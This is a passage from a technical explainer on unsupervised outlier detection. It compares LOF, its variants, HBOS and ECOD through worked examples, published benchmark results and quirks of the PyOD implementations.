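Each point then has one LOF for every k in the range, and Breunig and colleagues rank points by the highest. Taking the lowest could hide an outlier completely, as it would for the group of 10, and taking the average would make it stand out less. For k = 2 and 3 on the ten points, q still ranks first, with a highest LOF of 1.70. But an ordinary point also gets several chances to score high, so a threshold chosen for one value of k will tend to raise more false alarms when applied to the highest score over a range.

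### Hockey and football players

Breunig and colleagues tried LOF on sports data, with k from 30 to 50. On National Hockey League statistics, its results mostly matched those of Knorr and Ng's method. On points, plus-minus and penalty minutes, the older method flagged only Vladimir Konstantinov, who also had the highest LOF (2.4). On games, goals and shooting percentage, both methods flagged Chris Osgood (LOF 6.0) and Mario Lemieux (2.8). Steve Poapst ranked third by LOF (2.5). He had played three games and scored one goal, with a shooting percentage of 50%.

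The football data covered 375 players in the German Bundesliga in the 1998/99 season. The features were games played, goals per game, and the player's position coded as a whole number. Five players had LOF values above 1.5.

| Player | Position | Games | Goals | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Preetz | Offence | 34 | 23 | 1.87 |
| Michael Schjönberg | Defence | 15 | 6 | 1.70 |
| Hans-Jörg Butt | Goalkeeper | 34 | 7 | 1.67 |
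| Ulf Kirsten | Offence | 31 | 19 | 1.63 |
| Giovane Elber | Offence | 21 | 13 | 1.55 |

Preetz was the league's top scorer, so sorting by goals would find him. Butt is a better example of a local outlier. He scored about 0.2 goals per game, a third of the rate of the three forwards in the table, but he was the only goalkeeper to score. He took penalties for his team, and Schjönberg, a defender who scored far more often than most others in his position, did the same for his.

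The evidence is informal. Someone who knew the league confirmed that the five players made sense as outliers, but nobody had a list of the true outliers, so the test does not measure how many LOF missed.

### Duplicates

If at least k other points have the same coordinates as p, every reachability distance from p to its neighbours is 0, so p's density is infinite. Breunig and colleagues assume for simplicity that this does not happen, but it is common in data with rounded values or categories.

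Suppose the shoe shop stocks two more boxes of size 5, so that three points lie at (5, 5). At k = 2, each of the three has two identical neighbours and therefore an infinite density. The ordinary pairs at (4, 4) and (6, 6) have these boxes among their neighbours, so their LOF is infinite. Box q's LOF is also infinite, so LOF can no longer distinguish it from an ordinary pair in a size next to a popular one.

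Software usually avoids dividing by zero, but repeated values can still produce extreme scores. A GitHub contributor reported that in one implementation, when a value occurs more often than the number of neighbours, k, the repeated points get a density of 10 billion and points close to them get outlier scores above 10 million. The contributor proposed raising k to one more than the count of the most frequent value. But if one value occurred 50,000 times, every neighbourhood would have more than 50,000 members and would hardly be local.

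The remedy in the LOF paper measures the k-distance to the k-th distinct location. Removing duplicates before fitting has a similar effect. Either way, a value that occurred 50,000 times may have little more influence than one that occurred once, although its frequency is good evidence that it is ordinary.

### Cost and new inputs

Finding every point's neighbours takes most of the computing time. Without an index, a program compares each point with all the others, so the work grows with the square of the number of points. For 100,000 points, that is about 5 billion pairs. A spatial index, which lets the program skip distant regions, can reduce the growth to n log n, where n is the number of points. The index that Breunig and colleagues used worked very well with 2 and 5 features, but its performance deteriorated with 10 and 20. HBOS is much faster on large data sets because it doesn't search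 for neighbours.

Once the program has stored each point's neighbours for the largest k, computing LOF for another k takes only two passes over the stored distances, so trying a range of k takes little extra computation.

If a program scores points by their plain k-th neighbour distance and the user wants only the top n outliers, it can drop a point as soon as it has found k neighbours closer than the lowest score in the current top n. Ramaswamy and colleagues also group the points first so that they can discard whole groups at once, which made their program more than ten times as fast as the simpler methods. LOF cannot use the same shortcut directly, because a point's score depends on its neighbours' densities, even when those neighbours are clearly not outliers.

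A monitor does the computationally heavy step once, computing and storing the k-distance and density of every reference point. For each new input, it finds the k nearest reference points, computes the reachability distances and the input's density, and compares that density with the neighbours' stored densities. The stored values stay valid because the new input is not added to the reference set.

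With the nine diagonal points as reference data and k = 2, q again scores 1.70. At k = 3 it scores exactly 1.00. Every reference point near q has a 3-distance of 2.83, which is more than q's distance to any of them, so the smoothing gives q the same local density as its neighbors.

scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, has a separate mode for scoring new inputs, called novelty detection. Its documentation warns users not to apply this mode to the training data and notes that the results may differ from standard LOF. The reason is that a reference point scored as if it were new finds itself at distance 0. If q is in the reference data and the monitor then receives an exact copy of q, the copy scores 1.31 at k = 2 instead of 1.70. This is masking by a single contaminated record, and it helps explain why LOF lost more than the other detectors in Bershtman and Cohen's test with contaminated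 reference data.

### What a score of 1.5 means

A LOF of 1.5 means that a point's neighbours are on average 1.5 times as dense as the point, but it does not measure how unusual that is. In the *OPTICS-OF* example, no cluster point scored above 1.003, so the outlier at 1.4 was obvious, yet a threshold of 1.5 would miss it. In a second data set from the same paper, a loose group of points scored between 1.7 and 2.4, and Breunig and colleagues write that one could regard them as either outliers or a small sparse cluster.

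Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues, in *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores* (2011), add that the same LOF score can mean different things within one data set. A score of 1.4 is remarkable where points are evenly spaced, but some ordinary points may reach it by chance where the spacing is irregular. They also plotted the scores for a bell-shaped cluster surrounded by scattered outliers. The outliers generally scored higher, but there was no gap between the two groups' scores at which to set a threshold.

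scikit-learn nevertheless offers a default threshold, which it describes as "determined as in the original paper". The LOF paper does not derive a general threshold. The closest thing in it is the decision to discuss the football players who scored above 1.5.

### Variants of LOF

The connectivity-based outlier factor (COF) replaces density with a measure of how well a point connects to its neighbours. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2002), in *Enhancing Effectiveness of Outlier Detections for Low Density Patterns*, designed it for patterns such as lines, which can be as sparse as the outliers beside them. COF starts at a point and links its k neighbours one at a time, always adding the one closest to any point already in the chain. It averages the link lengths, giving the early ones more weight, and divides the result by the average of the same quantity for the neighbours.

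At k = 3, the links for q are 2.12, 1.41 and 1.41. Their weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so their weighted average is 1.77. For each of q's three neighbours, the long link comes last and gets the smallest weight, so the average is 1.53. The COF of q is 1.77/1.53, or 1.15, and no other point scores above 0.98. LOF ranked q eighth with the same k.

In a 2005 paper, Tang and colleagues compared LOF with the connectivity-based outlier factor (COF) on 100 points arranged to suit COF: 91 on two lines that meet, eight on a small circle and one stray point near where the lines meet. They counted the nine points off the lines as outliers. At every neighbourhood size k from 1 to 99, LOF scored at least one point on the lines higher than at least one outlier. At k = 13, COF separated the two groups completely but narrowly, scoring every outlier at least 1.076 and every point on the lines at most 1.

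Another variant, the subspace outlier degree, ignores features in which a point's neighbours vary a lot and measures the point's deviation in the others. Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues tested it in *Outlier Detection in Axis-Parallel Subspaces of High Dimensional Data* on 430 ordinary points and 20 outliers that differed in three features. LOF did well with few irrelevant features but got considerably worse as more were added, up to 97, while the subspace outlier degree stayed nearly perfect.

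Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues (2009) designed LoOP (local outlier probabilities) to give each point a score between 0 and 1 that users can read as the probability that the point is an outlier. This score is easier to interpret than a LOF of 1.7, but without labelled examples nobody can check whether 80% of the points that score 0.8 are outliers.

LOCI, the local correlation integral, uses all the points within a given radius instead of the k nearest neighbours, and does this for many radii. According to *LOCI* (2003), it derives a cut-off from the data, so the user does not have to choose one. It can also plot, for each point, the clusters around it, their diameters and the distances between them. The exact method is about as fast as earlier detectors, and an approximate version, aLOCI, takes time roughly proportional to the number of points.

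## Scoring features with histograms: HBOS

HBOS, the histogram-based outlier score, avoids the neighbour search that makes LOF slow and computes no distances between records. It measures how common each of a record's values is within its feature and adds up the results. Goldstein and Dengel (2012) proposed it in *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)* for large data sets and for fields such as network security, where operators need results immediately.

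### From histograms to a score

HBOS first builds a histogram for each feature. For a numeric feature, it divides the range of values into k bins and counts the records in each. For a categorical feature, it gives each category its own bar. It then divides the heights of all the bars in a histogram by the height of the tallest, so that the tallest has height 1. The score of a record p with d features is

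HBOS(p) = log(1/hist₁(p)) + log(1/hist₂(p)) + … + log(1/hist_d(p)),

where histᵢ(p) is the height of the bar that contains p's value for feature i.

With natural logarithms, a value in the tallest bar adds 0 to the score, a value in a bar half as tall adds 0.69, and a value in a bar a hundredth as tall adds 4.6. If 70% of a shop's customers pay by card, 28% in cash and 2% by transfer, the bar heights are 1, 0.4 and 0.029, and the payment methods add 0, 0.92 and 3.56.

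Adding the logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the inverse heights. Goldstein and Dengel prefer the sum because very large products can cause rounding errors. The sum also lets an operator see how much each feature contributed to a high score. But several mildly uncommon values can outweigh one very rare value. Seven values in bars half as tall as the tallest in their histograms add 4.9 to the score, more than the 4.6 from a single value in a bar one hundredth as tall as the tallest.

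Goldstein and Dengel scale each feature's tallest bar to 1 to give every feature equal weight, but this doesn't change the ranking, because dividing all of a feature's heights by the same number adds the same amount to every record's score. A feature with a few very rare values can still affect the ranking far more than one whose bars are all about equally tall. The scaling makes scores easier to read, because the lowest possible score is always 0.

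### HBOS on the ten points

Both features of the ten-point data set run from 1 to 9, so three equal-width bins are each 2.67 wide.

| Bin | First feature: points (height) | Second feature: points (height) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.67 | 4 (1.00) | 3 (0.75) |
| 3.67 to 6.33 | 3 (0.75) | 3 (0.75) |
| 6.33 to 9 | 3 (0.75) | 4 (1.00) |

The point q = (3.5, 6.5) falls in the fullest bin of both features, so it scores 0, the lowest possible score. The point (4, 4) falls in a bar of height 0.75 in both features and scores 2 × log(1/0.75), or 0.575, as do (5, 5) and (6, 6). The other six points on the diagonal score 0.288.

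HBOS therefore ranks the only outlier last, so its AUROC is 0. With two bins of five points each, q still scores 0 and all the other points score higher. HBOS misses q because it treats the features as independent, a weakness that *Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)* (2025) tries to correct.

### Equal-width and equal-count bins

Goldstein and Dengel offer two ways to divide a numeric feature into k bins. Equal-width bins span ranges of the same length, and each bar's height is the share of records in its bin. Equal-count bins each hold N/k consecutive values from the sorted list of N. Their bars all have the same area, so a bar's height is that area divided by the distance between the bin's first and last values. Bars in sparse regions are therefore wide and low. For either kind, Goldstein and Dengel mention a common rule of thumb that sets k to the square root of N.

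They recommend equal-count bins, especially when a feature has a long tail or its distribution is unknown. Outliers often leave large gaps in the range of values, and most equal-width bins fall in those gaps. *The Adjusted Histogram-Based Outlier Score* (Binzat and Yıldıztepe, 2023) illustrates this with 99 values between 0 and 1 and one value of 10. Ten equal-width bins put almost all the ordinary values in the first bin and leave most of the others empty. The value of 10 still gets a high score, but HBOS can no longer detect anything unusual between 0 and 1. If the ordinary values formed two groups near 0 and 1, a stray value of 0.5 would score 0.

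Equal-count bins keep the detail between 0 and 1, but they can give some ordinary values the same high score as the outlier. The last of ten bins has to hold ten values, so it contains the outlier and the nine largest ordinary values. If the ordinary values are evenly spaced, this bin is about 100 times as wide as the others, and all ten of its values score about 4.6. Binzat and Yıldıztepe point out that this increases false alarms.

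In a comparison on 11 public data sets, equal-width bins had the higher AUROC on six and equal-count bins on five. Some differences were large. Equal-count bins scored 0.916 against 0.832 for equal-width bins on annthyroid, a set of thyroid patients' records, but 0.788 against 0.936 on pendigits, a set of handwritten digits. Equal-width bins had the larger area under the precision-recall curve on eight of the 11 sets. These results do not support a general preference for equal-count bins.

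Another way to handle gaps is to keep equal-width bins but make them narrower. The Freedman–Diaconis rule sets the width to twice the interquartile range divided by the cube root of N, so a single extreme value barely affects the width. In the example with 100 values, the rule gives a width of about 0.22, which spreads the ordinary values over about five bins instead of one.

Binzat and Yıldıztepe combine this rule with a correction that replaces each bar's height with the average of that bar and its two neighbours. Suppose one record is alone in a bin between an empty bin and a bin of 30, and another is alone in a bin between two empty bins. Plain HBOS gives both records the same score. Averaging changes the heights of their bins from 1 to 10.3 and 0.33, so the second record scores higher. The corrected version had the highest AUROC, alone or tied, on most of the 11 data sets, but the differences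 between the three versions were not statistically significant.

Repeated values complicate equal-count bins because equal values must share a bin. Paulauskas and Baskys (2019), in *Application of Histogram-Based Outlier Scores to Detect Computer Network Anomalies*, give the example of twelve values: eight 1s, two 2s and two 9s. Two bins of six would separate the 1s, so the program puts all eight 1s in the first bin and the other four values in the second. The first bin's width, the distance between its first and last values, is then 0, and its height would be infinite. Software has to give such a bin some minimum width.

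### How well it detected outliers

Goldstein and Dengel compared HBOS with ten other detectors on three small data sets. The breast-cancer set describes cell nuclei in medical images, with ten malignant cases as the outliers. The other two, pen-global and pen-local, contain handwritten digits. In pen-global, the digit 8 is normal and all other digits are outliers. In pen-local, the outliers are ten 4s among thousands of other digits.

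They gave each detector its best parameter settings, which they could identify only by using the labels. Goldstein and Uchida later tested HBOS and LOF on data sets with the same names, but averaged the results over 10 to 50 bins for HBOS and 10 to 50 neighbours for LOF. The table shows the AUROCs from both studies and the data set sizes from the later one.

| Data set | Records (outliers) | HBOS, best setting | LOF, best setting | HBOS, average | LOF, average |
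|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 367 (10) | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| Pen-global | 809 (90) | 0.921 | 0.886 | 0.748 | 0.850 |
| Pen-local | 6,724 (10) | 0.765 | 0.988 | 0.680 | 0.988 |

HBOS matched LOF on breast cancer but did much worse on pen-local, where the outliers are local. On pen-global, HBOS did better than LOF with the best settings but worse on average. An operator without labels cannot identify the best settings, so the averages are a better guide to likely performance.

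The standard deviation of the AUROC was only 0.02 as the number of bins varied from 10 to 50, so a change within that range can't by itself explain the drop from 0.921 to 0.748 on pen-global. Goldstein and Uchida used equal-count bins throughout, so the 2012 result may have come from equal-width bins or from a number of bins outside that range.

The three data sets also give an incomplete picture of HBOS. Goldstein and Uchida tested 19 detectors on ten data sets, and HBOS had the highest AUROC on three of them: breast cancer, thyroid disease and a large set of network traffic. HBOS scored 0.915 on the thyroid data, where LOF scored 0.647, and 0.999 on the network traffic, where LOF scored 0.596. But on aloi, a set of object images, HBOS scored 0.476, slightly worse than chance.

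### Run times

On a data set with 1,000,000 rows and 15 features, Goldstein and Dengel report that HBOS took 38 seconds with equal-width bins and 46 seconds with equal-count bins. LOF took 23 hours and 46 minutes, about 2,250 times as long as the faster version of HBOS. That data set is not public, but Goldstein and Uchida also timed both methods on the network traffic data, which has about 620,000 rows. HBOS took less than 4 seconds and LOF almost nine hours.

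The speed advantage is much smaller on small data sets. On the 809 rows of pen-global, HBOS was about seven times as fast, at 4 milliseconds compared with 28. The advantage grows with the data because HBOS's running time rises only in proportion to the number of rows. Equal-count bins take slightly longer on large data sets because the program has to sort each feature's values.

A monitor that uses HBOS needs to store only the bin edges and heights, not the reference records. The time to score a new input depends on the number of features and bins, but not on the number of records used to build the histograms.

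### Empty bins and values outside the range

When HBOS scores the rows of a fixed table, every value falls in a bin that contains at least one record. A new input can have a value that falls in an empty bin, where the height is 0 and log(1/0) is infinite, or outside the reference range, where there is no bin. The 2012 paper applies HBOS only to fixed tables and does not cover either case.

Paulauskas and Baskys solved both problems by adding each new input to the reference data before scoring it, so the input's bin always contains at least one record. But their data had 41 features, so a monitor that followed this method literally would have to rebuild 41 histograms for every input.

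PyOD, a Python library of outlier detectors, keeps the histograms fixed instead. Its version of HBOS (Zhao, *Source code for pyod.models.hbos*) uses ten equal-width bins by default and has two settings for new inputs. PyOD adds the smoothing setting, alpha (0.1 by default), to every bar's height before taking the logarithm, so that an empty bin gets a finite score. With the default tolerance setting, tol = 0.5, a value up to half a bin width outside the range counts as part of the nearest bin. A value farther out gets the same score as the emptiest bin. dtaianomaly's *HistogramBasedOutlierScore*, a time-series detector built on PyOD's, has the same defaults.

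If a feature has no empty bins, even an extreme value scores no higher than the rarest values in the reference data. With the ten points as reference data and three bins, a new input of (100, 100) gets the same score as (4, 4). If a hospital's reference temperatures fill every bin between 36 and 40 °C, a reading of 60 °C adds no more to the score than a reading in the least common bin. A separate rule that flags any value outside the reference range would catch both inputs.

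The smoothing also makes PyOD's scores depend on units, unlike those of the original method with equal-width bins. PyOD uses each bin's density, which is the share of records in the bin divided by the bin's width, instead of scaling the tallest bar to 1. Suppose half of all incomes fall in one bin that is $20,000 wide. In dollars, its density is 0.000025, which is negligible beside the added 0.1, so the bin gets almost the same score as an empty one. In millions of dollars, its density is 25, and an empty bin scores about 8 higher (PyOD uses base-2 logarithms). Features with large numbers can therefore have almost no influence unless the operator rescales them first. PiML, another Python package, standardises the features by default before running PyOD's HBOS.

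Even after standardising, an alpha of 0.1 limits how much one feature can contribute. A bell-shaped feature with a standard deviation of 1 has a peak density of about 0.4. Adding alpha raises the fullest bin to about 0.5 and the emptiest to about 0.1, so their scores differ by only log₂(5), or about 2.3. Reducing alpha to 0.001 increases the difference to about 8.6, which gives a single very rare value more influence.

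Values that fall exactly on the edge between two bins can also get the wrong score. Zhao's code counts such a value in the upper bin when it builds the histogram but uses the height of the lower bin when it computes the score. With the default ten bins, the ten-point data set has an edge at 5 and the bin below it is empty, so the point (5, 5) gets the highest score. The problem is worst for whole-number features. If a feature runs from 0 to 10, ten bins put an edge at every whole number, and a value of 7 gets the score that belongs to 6. Using eleven bins avoids this.

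### How much the number of bins matters

Too few or too many bins can make HBOS useless. With a single bin, every record scores 0. With so many equal-width bins that each holds at most one record, all the occupied bins have the same height and every record again scores 0. The usual rules for choosing the number of bins can give very different results. For 67,344 records, the square-root rule gives about 259 bins, while Sturges' rule, the default in the statistical language R, rounds 1 + log₂ N up to give 18.

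Paulauskas and Baskys measured the effect on NSL-KDD, a public data set of normal network connections and attacks. They used 67,343 normal connections as reference data and tested HBOS on 22,544 others, of which 12,833 were attacks. They scored the results with the F-measure, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged connections that are attacks and equals 1 for a perfect detector. With equal-width bins, the best F-measure was 0.86 regardless of the number of bins.

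The number of bins affected how precisely the threshold had to be set. With 25 bins, any threshold from 10 to 33 gave an F-measure above 0.8, a range of 23 units. With 259 or more bins, the range widened to 29 units. It also shifted, so an operator who changes the number of bins should set the threshold again.

The F-measure may have stayed stable partly because of the data. When k was 259, 36 of the 41 features had few enough distinct values for each value to have its own bin, so adding more bins could change little. Features with many distinct values, such as incomes or sensor readings, may be more sensitive to the number of bins.

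## Scoring features by tail probability: ECOD

ECOD (empirical-cumulative-distribution-based outlier detection) scores each feature separately, as HBOS does, but needs no bins. For a given value, it counts the reference values that are at least as extreme in the same direction. *ECOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that rare events often lie in the tails of a distribution, its low and high ends.

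### Left and right tails

For a value z of one feature, with n values in the reference data, ECOD computes two shares:

left(z) = (number of reference values at or below z) / n

right(z) = (number of reference values at or above z) / n

The left share is the ordinary ECDF. If 20 of 1,000 deliveries took 90 minutes or longer, right(90) is 0.02. Both shares include values equal to z, so neither can be 0 for a row in the table.

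ECOD takes the negative natural logarithm of each share, so rarer values add more to the score. A share of 0.02, for example, adds 3.9. As in HBOS, adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the shares, and the product is a true joint probability only if the features are independent.

Outliers can lie in either tail, so ECOD computes three sums for each record and keeps the largest:

- The left-only sum uses the left share of every feature.
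- The right-only sum uses the right share of every feature.
- The automatic sum uses one tail per feature, chosen by the feature's skewness.

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign and gives the largest differences the most weight, so a long right tail makes the skewness positive. ECOD uses the left share if the skewness is negative and the right share otherwise. Incomes usually have a long right tail, so high incomes would count as suspicious in the automatic sum.

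Li and colleagues illustrate the choice of tail with 180 ordinary points near the top right corner of a square and 20 outliers scattered across it. Scoring by the left shares finds the outliers well, while scoring by the right shares flags the largest ordinary points. Averaging the two tails finds about half of the outliers. Choosing the tail by skewness works here because both features have a long left tail. The outliers largely create that tail, so the rule suits data in which most outliers lie on the same side.

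On 30 public data sets, the full method had an average AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.781 for the average of both tails, 0.714 for the right tail alone and 0.506 for the left. The published figures for individual data sets are less reliable. On one breast-cancer set, the right tail alone has an AUROC of 0.641 in one table and an average precision of 0.987 in another. The two figures cannot both be correct, because such a high average precision means nearly all outliers rank above nearly all inliers, which would put the AUROC close to 1.

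### ECOD on the ten points

Four of the ten left shoes are size 3.5 or smaller and seven are size 3.5 or larger, so the first feature of q = (3.5, 6.5) has a left share of 0.4 and a right share of 0.7. The second feature, the right shoe's size, has a left share of 0.7 and a right share of 0.4. The left-only and right-only sums are therefore both −ln(0.4 × 0.7), or 1.273.

The automatic sum is lower, at 0.713. The nine matching pairs are symmetrical, but q gives the first feature a slight positive skew and the second a slight negative one, so the automatic sum uses a share of 0.7 for both features. The score for q is the largest of the three sums, 1.273.

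The middle pair, (5, 5), scores 1.386, because the automatic sum uses a share of 0.5 twice. The ends of the line, (1, 1) and (9, 9), each have a share of 0.1 in both features and score 4.605. Every pair on the diagonal scores higher than q, so ECOD's AUROC on this data set is 0, the same as HBOS's.

### COPOD, the earlier version

*COPOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), short for copula-based outlier detector, had already introduced almost the same method. A copula is a function that combines the features' marginal distributions into their joint distribution, so it contains all the information about how the features depend on one another.

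COPOD does not use that information. An empirical copula gives the share of records that are at or below a point in every feature at once. For (5, 5), that is five of the ten boxes, or 0.5. The derivation in the COPOD paper replaces this share with the product of the separate shares, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The two agree in general only if the features are independent. COPOD then takes the largest of the same three sums that ECOD uses.

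The ECOD paper drops most of the copula theory and states the independence assumption explicitly. It also adds three rival detectors to the comparison and removes one. The score formula stays the same.

The accuracy figures for COPOD and ECOD also agree to within rounding, and the 16 run times on artificial data are identical except that the ECOD paper omits the fourth decimal. Two separate timing runs would almost certainly differ, so the ECOD figures look like reprinted COPOD measurements rather than independent evidence that the method works.

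### What the software computes

For each feature, PyOD's version of ECOD (Li and Zhao, in *Unsupervised Outlier Detection Using Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions (ECOD)*) takes the larger of the two tail terms, then adds the results across features. The ECOD paper adds across features first, then takes the largest sum. For each feature, PyOD's version of COPOD (Li and Zhao, in *Source code for pyod.models.copod*) takes either the term chosen by skewness or the average of both tail terms, whichever is larger.

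| Point | Published formula | PyOD's ECOD | PyOD's COPOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (9, 9) | 4.605 | 4.605 | 3.454 |
| (2, 2) and (8, 8) | 3.219 | 3.219 | 2.467 |
| (3, 3) and (7, 7) | 2.408 | 2.408 | 1.918 |
| (4, 4) and (6, 6) | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1.518 |
| (5, 5) | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| q | 1.273 | 1.833 | 1.273 |

PyOD's ECOD ranks q fourth from the bottom instead of last, which raises the AUROC from 0 to 0.33. The difference between PyOD's formula and the published one matters more for records that are very low in one feature and very high in another. Suppose a box holds a size 1 left shoe and a size 9 right shoe. Using the shares of the ten points, the published formula gives this box 2.303, a lower score than the ordinary pair (3, 3), because each one-sided sum includes only one of the two extreme values. PyOD's formula includes both and gives 4.605, the same score as the two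 ends of the line.

The largest sum among all 2^d ways of choosing a tail for each of d features is the sum of each feature's larger term. Finding it takes only d comparisons, so there is no need to try every combination, which Li and colleagues wrote would be impractical. PyOD's ECOD computes this sum.

This makes the skewness step almost redundant in PyOD's ECOD, because the tail term it chooses can never exceed the larger of the two. The exception is a feature with a skewness of exactly 0, where the code adds the two terms. A value at the median then contributes about 1.39 instead of 0.69.

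### New inputs and their batch

A new input below every reference value has a left share of 0, which causes the same problem as an empty bin in HBOS. PyOD avoids this by adding the new inputs to the reference data before it computes the shares, so an input's score depends on the other inputs in its batch.

Suppose there are 10,000 reference records and a new input has the highest value ever seen in one feature. Scored alone, it has a right share of 1/10,001, which contributes 9.2. If it arrives in a batch with 199 copies of itself, the share is 200/10,200 and the contribution falls to 3.9. An attacker can therefore make each request look less unusual by sending many similar ones at once, even if the stored reference data is clean.

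Scoring inputs one at a time prevents this, but PyOD then recomputes the shares for the entire reference set at every call. A monitor could instead store each feature's sorted reference values and use binary search to find a new value's position. With 10,000 values, that takes about 14 comparisons per feature. Adding 1 to the count and to n, as if the input were the only new record, keeps the share above 0.

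Refitting has a similar problem. If an operator calls PyOD's fit function a second time on the same detector, the code computes the reference scores and alarm threshold from the old and new reference data together. It then discards the old data, so it scores later inputs against the new data alone but compares their scores with a threshold based on both sets. Creating a new detector for each refit avoids the mismatch.

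### Why one extreme value may not stand out

ECOD uses only the order of the values, so its scores don't reflect how far an extreme value lies beyond the others. In a table of n records, the smallest possible share is 1/n, so a feature can add at most ln n to a sum. This limit is 6.9 for 1,000 records, 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million. If the highest of 10,000 reference temperatures is 40.5 °C, new readings of 41 °C and 60 °C get the same score because the feature's contribution has saturated, or reached its limit.

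This ceiling also has an advantage. A single faulty value, however large, barely changes the shares of the other records.

Saturation becomes a serious weakness when there are many features. For an ordinary record, the right share of a continuous feature is roughly uniform between 0 and 1, so its negative logarithm has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the d features are independent, the right-only sum has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √d. With 100 features, ordinary records score about 100, give or take 10.

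If one of the 100 features has the most extreme value in 10,000 records, it adds 9.2 instead of the expected 1, so the sum rises by 8.2, or about 0.8 standard deviations. Many ordinary records score higher by chance. With four features, the same value would raise the sum by 4.1 standard deviations. Each additional feature adds random variation that can hide the extreme value, and a more extreme value would not raise the sum further because the feature's score has saturated at 9.2.

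Twenty moderately high values have a larger effect. If 20 of the 100 features each have a right share of 0.1, each adds 2.3 instead of 1, and the sum rises by about 2.6 standard deviations. ECOD is therefore better at finding records that are somewhat extreme in many features than records with one extreme value.

PyOD's formula does not solve the problem. The larger of a feature's two tail terms has a mean of 1.69 and a standard deviation of 1, so the total over 100 independent features has a mean of about 169 and still has a standard deviation of 10.

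An operator who worries about single faulty sensors can also set an alarm on the largest contribution from any one feature. This alarm would catch the 60 °C reading however many other features there are. With 100 features and 10,000 reference records, at most about 2% of ordinary new inputs would have a value outside the reference range in at least one feature.

### The test on 30 data sets

Li and colleagues compared ECOD with 11 other detectors on 30 public data sets. They used 60% of each set for training and 40% for testing, and averaged the results over ten trials.

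| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| ECOD | 0.825 | 0.565 |
| Isolation forest | 0.809 | 0.538 |
| HBOS | 0.797 | 0.509 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.447 |
| LOF | 0.697 | 0.378 |

ECOD had the highest AUROC, alone or tied, on 13 data sets and the highest average precision on 11. According to Li and colleagues, ECOD outperformed HBOS because HBOS gives all values in a bin the same score and requires the user to choose the number of bins, which is hard without labels.

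ECOD did poorly on some datasets, which its average score does not show. On ionosphere, which contains radar measurements, ECOD scored 0.831, while the nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.927. On optdigits, which contains handwritten digits, ECOD scored 0.733 and HBOS scored 0.873. On speech, which has 400 features, ECOD scored 0.485, slightly worse than chance, but this was still the second-best result of the 12 detectors. The best was a detector based on angles between points, which scored 0.627 and was the only one to do better than chance.

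Li and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of four data sets. ECOD did well on the two where the outliers lay in the tail of at least one feature. On the other two, ionosphere and speech, the outliers were mixed in with the ordinary points. Li and colleagues argue that an outlier is unlikely to resemble normal points in every feature, which would explain why ECOD works on most data sets. Box q, however, is an outlier that does resemble normal points in every feature.

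The choice of data sets also makes the averages less informative. Arrhythmia, ionosphere, pima and shuttle each appear in two versions, so the 30 results are not fully independent. Outliers make up 44% of the heart-disease set, far more than a monitor would normally encounter. ECOD also did not lead in tests on other collections. Its mean AUROC was below that of HBOS in Bershtman and Cohen's tests, and Han and colleagues found no clear winner among unsupervised detectors in ADBench.

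### Is it parameter-free and linear?

Li and colleagues call ECOD parameter-free. It does not need a number of neighbours, as LOF does, or a number of bins, as HBOS does, so an operator without labels to tune them with has fewer settings to get wrong.

ECOD's rule for using the tails was chosen with the help of labels, however. Four rules were compared on the same 30 data sets, and the one with the best results was kept. Its AUROC was 0.043 higher than that of the next best rule, the average of both tails, a gap more than twice ECOD's lead over isolation forest. The tail rule therefore matters, even though users don't have to choose it.

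Flagging an input still requires a threshold. PyOD's ECOD sets it using a parameter called contamination, the expected share of outliers, which doesn't affect the scores. The default is 0.1, which means about 10% of the reference records count as outliers. An operator who keeps this default with clean reference data should expect to flag about one ordinary input in ten.

The paper also states that running time grows in proportion to n × d, where n is the number of records and d the number of features. Computing an ECDF for every value normally requires sorting the feature, which takes time proportional to n log n with general sorting methods. The difference is small in practice. An increase from 1,000 records to a million multiplies n by 1,000 and n log n by 2,000.

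The measured times do not exactly match linear or n log n growth. With 10 features, going from 100,000 to a million records increased the time from 0.64 to 11.4 seconds, a factor of about 18. Linear growth would give a factor of 10, and n log n growth would give 12. With 10,000 features, the same increase in records multiplied the time by only 9.5. Memory use may explain some of this variation.

Li and colleagues report that their largest run, on a table of a million records with 10,000 features, took about 90 minutes on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The table's 10 billion numbers take up 80 GB at the usual eight bytes each. PyOD's code loads the whole table and creates several more of the same size, so an operator is unlikely to be able to repeat this run on a similar laptop.

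ECOD is fast on smaller tables. In the comparison, it averaged 0.228 seconds per data set, while HBOS averaged 0.046, isolation forest 0.887 and LOF 5.362.

### Which features caused the alarm

ECOD can show how much each feature contributed to a score. Li and colleagues demonstrate this on breast-cancer data, in which each cell sample has nine features graded from 1 to 10. They plot the nine contributions for sample 70, which is malignant. For each feature, one reference line marks the 99th percentile of the contributions in the data set. A second marks roughly the 65th percentile, because about 35% of the samples are malignant.

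Three features reach the upper line: uniformity of cell size, the size of single epithelial cells, and mitoses (a measure of cell division). The other six stay below the lower line. A doctor can therefore see which measurements to check first.

The plot also shows how coarse features affect ECOD. Li and colleagues suggest a contribution of 4.61, or a share of 1%, as a possible cut-off for an unusual feature. The vertical axis of their plot ends at about 3, a share of 5%, so all nine features fall well below that cut-off. The features have only ten grades, so many samples share the top one. If 8% of the samples have a grade of 10 on a feature, that feature can contribute at most −ln(0.08), or about 2.5, to any sample's score. A percentile line adjusts to this limit, unlike a fixed cut-off.

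This kind of explanation shows which features are unusual but not why. The paper interprets the high mitoses grade as a sign that the cells are more likely to reproduce by mitosis than by meiosis. This is wrong, because meiosis produces only egg and sperm cells. A high grade means that many cells are dividing, which is a common sign of cancer.

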